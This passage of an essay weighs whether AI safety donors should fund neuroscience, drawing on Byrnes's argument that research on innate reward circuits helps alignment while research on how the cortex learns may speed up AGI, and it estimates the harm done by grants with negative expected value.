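The plan does affect what to fund. If analysis will soon be cheap, a donor might put off paying for it and spend the money now on collecting data, which will stay slow. That is a reason to fund recordings and tissue imaging rather than salaries for people to interpret them, at least where the data would be ready within a few years.

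Some people expect more time. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI will arrive in 5 to 25 years, but adds that it could be sooner or later. He argues that today's language models can't carry out a long project alone, such as founding and growing a company over several years. That argument has weakened since January because OpenAI's research intern can do tasks lasting a few days, though that is still far from several years.

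Even a long wait might not be enough for the largest projects. When Byrnes suggested in 2023 that it was "not crazy to hope for" complete wiring maps of primate brains in the 2020s, a software engineer at a Princeton lab that maps brain wiring replied that even a mouse map in roughly a decade was somewhat optimistic. Newer methods have since made the five-year forecast for a mouse more plausible, but that forecast doesn't extend to primates, and a human emulation would need to copy the values of a human brain.

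### Research that could make AI more dangerous

Finishing research in time is a drawback if the result is harmful. Nielsen (2024) describes differential technological development as slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that improve safety, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Differential progress applies the same idea to knowledge. The order in which people learn things matters, so a discovery that is harmless in 2040 could be dangerous in 2030.

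Byrnes gives the most detailed argument for neuroscience. It begins with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it reward. Someone who touches a hot stove once learns not to do it again. A scientist can ask how the brain learns from the pain, which is a question about the learning algorithm, or why the brain treats the burn as bad, which is a question about the reward function.

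Scientists can study the learning algorithm without knowing much about the reward function, because they need only one thing a rat likes, such as cheese, and one it dislikes, such as an electric shock. Byrnes's impression is that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on learning and almost none that directly address what the reward function is. He thinks the reward function matters much more for safety than the learning algorithm, especially the parts that underlie kindness and moral feeling.

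Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* presents Byrnes's division of the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem as a remarkable synthesis. The essay's author had proposed a related idea in 2016, that evolution gave the brain many specialised cost functions to train different parts of the cortex. Other scientists reject part of Byrnes's account. Many evolutionary psychologists, for example, think the cortex comes with built-in modules, whereas Byrnes believes it learns from scratch.

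In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion* (2026), Byrnes rates research programmes out of five stars. These are the ratings most relevant to brain research.

| Research programme | Stars | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer human social instincts | 5 | The circuits behind them could show how an AI's rewards might lead it to care about people |
| Design better reward functions for AI | 4 | AI researchers study how to maximise rewards much more than which rewards to choose |
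| Check Byrnes's claims about the brain | 3 | The rest of the series depends on them, but parts of the work come close to explaining how the brain learns |
| Explain in detail how the brain learns | −5 | Others could use the answer to build AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe |

Byrnes revised the series in January 2026, and the new version includes both the five-star and the minus-five rating. The main addition to the list is the programme on reward functions, which he raises to five stars when it focuses narrowly on alignment. He wants scientists to understand the steering parts of the brain long before they understand the learning parts.

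Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, thinks neuroscientists are on course to understand the cortex and other learning areas before the hypothalamus and brainstem. He claims that almost all of the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the learning areas. The cortex is also easier to understand, in his view, because its structure is fairly uniform, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of separate circuits with different functions. Researchers rarely trace those circuits unless they are relevant to a well-studied disease. They know a lot about hunger circuits, for instance, because of research on obesity.

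This pattern is a good argument against treating low funding as a judgment of the research's value. If Byrnes is right, the circuits most relevant to safety are neglected because they are tedious to map and have few medical uses, and neither fact shows that studying them would be a poor use of a safety donor's money.

The same reasoning leads Byrnes to favour wiring maps. A map of the cortex mostly records what one brain has already learned, so it gives only indirect clues about how the learning happened. A map of the hypothalamus would show the innate circuits, though scientists would still have to interpret it and run follow-up experiments. Byrnes also suspects that human social drives differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees, which would limit what scientists could learn from a mouse map.

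By this standard, the roadmap's seventh proposal, on the brain's loss functions, needs to be split. Finding out which social events the brain treats as rewarding would rate highly, but finding out how the cortex uses those signals to learn would rate very badly. One grant could easily pay for both.

#### Grants with negative value

If research can do harm, a grant can have negative value. Suppose a project has a 60 percent chance of improving safety by 1 unit and a 40 percent chance of worsening it by 2. Its expected value is 0.6 − 0.8, or −0.2. Neglectedness doesn't make such a project worth funding. In the formula for the marginal dollar, a negative k makes the result negative, and a smaller field makes it more negative, because the first people to fund dangerous knowledge do more harm than those who join when it is nearly complete.

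The size of the harm depends on how much neuroscience contributes to AI. At the lower estimate of $1.4 billion for 2026, AI safety philanthropy is about $3.8 million a day. If a discovery brought AGI forward by one day, safety researchers would lose a day of preparation. A $1 million grant that led to the discovery would then do more harm than good, even if it was otherwise as useful as the average safety grant.

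The whole brain emulation memo's central estimate is that neuroscience will contribute about 3 percent of future AI progress, or 11 days of progress a year. Funders spend $1 billion to $4 billion a year on research into how the brain computes, so each $1 million would contribute 4 to 16 minutes of progress. At $3.8 million a day, that lost time is worth between $10,000 and $42,000, so the harm from an average grant would be small.

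Byrnes expects AGI to use something like the brain's own algorithms, so he would reject the 3 percent. If neuroscience contributed half of future progress, each $1 million in funding would cost safety researchers time worth between $175,000 and $700,000. A grant to directly study how the cortex learns could do several times more harm than the average grant, in which case it would almost certainly do more harm than good. These figures exclude AI companies' safety spending, and including it would raise the cost of each lost day.

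*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* extends the worry to brain emulation. Its author admits to being no expert in neuroscience and to having formed the view recently, and says wiring maps may be an exception because making them doesn't require understanding how the brain learns. Byrnes likes the idea of emulating a human brain before building another kind of AGI, since people would know roughly what they were getting, but he doubts that it can happen in that order. Anyone who understands a brain well enough to emulate it probably also understands it well enough to build a brain-like AGI, and somebody would likely do that first.

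### Would brain-like AI be safer?

Some funders and researchers hope that AI will become more like the brain, and see progress in that direction as good for safety. Mineault and colleagues argue that engineers could build systems with a familiar, human-like intelligence, which people already know how to deal with. Astera's founder Jed McCaleb similarly argues that people would be able to understand such a system. If they are right, an insight that helps people build brain-like AI might reduce risk even if it brings AGI forward, because brain-like AI would take the place of a less familiar kind.

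Byrnes answers that a system can learn like a human without wanting anything that humans want. If programmers get the reward function wrong, he expects a brain-like AGI to be callously indifferent to people. His example is MuZero, a program that learned to play board games. If its programmers set every reward to zero, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice.

Byrnes also gives little weight to the hope that a brain-like system would be easier to interpret than a language model. He leaves the comparison open, because either way people would have to make sense of millions of learned concepts that kept changing as the system ran. A company that kept pausing its AGI to check those concepts could lose to a competitor that didn't.

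Both sides accept that a good outcome depends on copying the right parts of the brain. Mineault and colleagues favored proposals that would help safety without drastically increasing AI capabilities, and they concede that much past work in NeuroAI aimed to increase those capabilities. They disagree with Byrnes mainly about which parts are useful to copy. Studying the cortex is worthwhile if people behave safely largely because of robust perception and the ability to model other minds. But if they do so because of innate drives, a better copy of the cortex would make an AI more capable without making it kinder.

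Byrnes has the stronger argument about motives. Understanding other people's feelings helps a con artist as much as a nurse, so something else must make the nurse kind. But much of AI safety isn't about motives. An image-recognition model that resists adversarial examples is safer in an ordinary sense, whatever its reward function, and neuroscientists can study that resistance without explaining how the cortex learns.

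A sceptic also can't fully maintain both that neuroscience will come too late to help and that it could do serious harm. If language models lead to AGI within three years, most neuroscience will be too late to help or to do much harm. If AGI takes twenty years and depends on discoveries about the brain, the research has time to help, and its direction matters a great deal. Donors who aren't sure which to expect should look for projects that do reasonably well in both cases, such as short experiments on innate social drives.

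### What funders have said

The most direct statement from a funder is Byrnes's recollection that a "high-level AI safety funder" once confidently told him that people's desire for friendship and justice comes purely from reason. Anyone who believed this would have little reason to pay for research on the hypothalamus, because they would expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to work out for itself why it should be kind.

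Besides the reply about MuZero, Byrnes points out that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate parenting, aggression and other social behaviour. Byrnes also relies on David Hume's principle that facts about how things are cannot by themselves establish how they ought to be. By that principle, a cortex that only learned to predict the world would never arrive at a reason to improve it. Many philosophers would dispute this argument, but the evidence from rodents is hard to reconcile with the funder's view.

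The funder thought about the question before refusing to support one kind of brain research, and others can challenge that conclusion. But it is one person's opinion, reported by someone who disagrees with it and doesn't name the funder, and it doesn't apply to work on robust vision or on looking inside AI models.

Other funders' decisions are harder to interpret. Coefficient Giving's call for technical research focuses on language models, which puts much of the roadmap out of scope. A funder might choose that focus because it studied neuroscience and rejected it, or because language models are the systems that worry it most. Foresight's shift away from neurotechnology is stronger evidence that low funding is deserved, since Foresight has read applications and seen results, but it may have changed priorities without being disappointed in the earlier work.

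Funding may also be low partly because there are too few good proposals. Byrnes cites an estimate of about $150 million a year for AGI safety, using data up to 2024 and including the safety teams at AI companies. He says almost all of it goes to language models and governance, and guesses that technical alignment research on other kinds of AI gets well under 1 percent, or less than $1.5 million. Yet he thinks people with good ideas in this small subfield have a decent chance of finding money. If so, more money alone would not produce many more good projects.

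Scientists who work for ordinary funders may have little opportunity to develop such ideas. Early on, Byrnes looked for projects that would both help with AGI safety and satisfy a conventional funder. He concluded that blogging about safety in the time left by a full-time job and two young children was far more useful than working full-time on such a compromise would have been.

Byrnes suggests turning some of his open problems into specific requests for proposals. A funder that did this for social instincts would learn something about why the area gets so little money. Strong applications would probably mean that other funders had overlooked the area. If few neuroscientists applied, or reviewers found the experiments too slow or too close to the brain's learning algorithms, the low funding would look more deserved.
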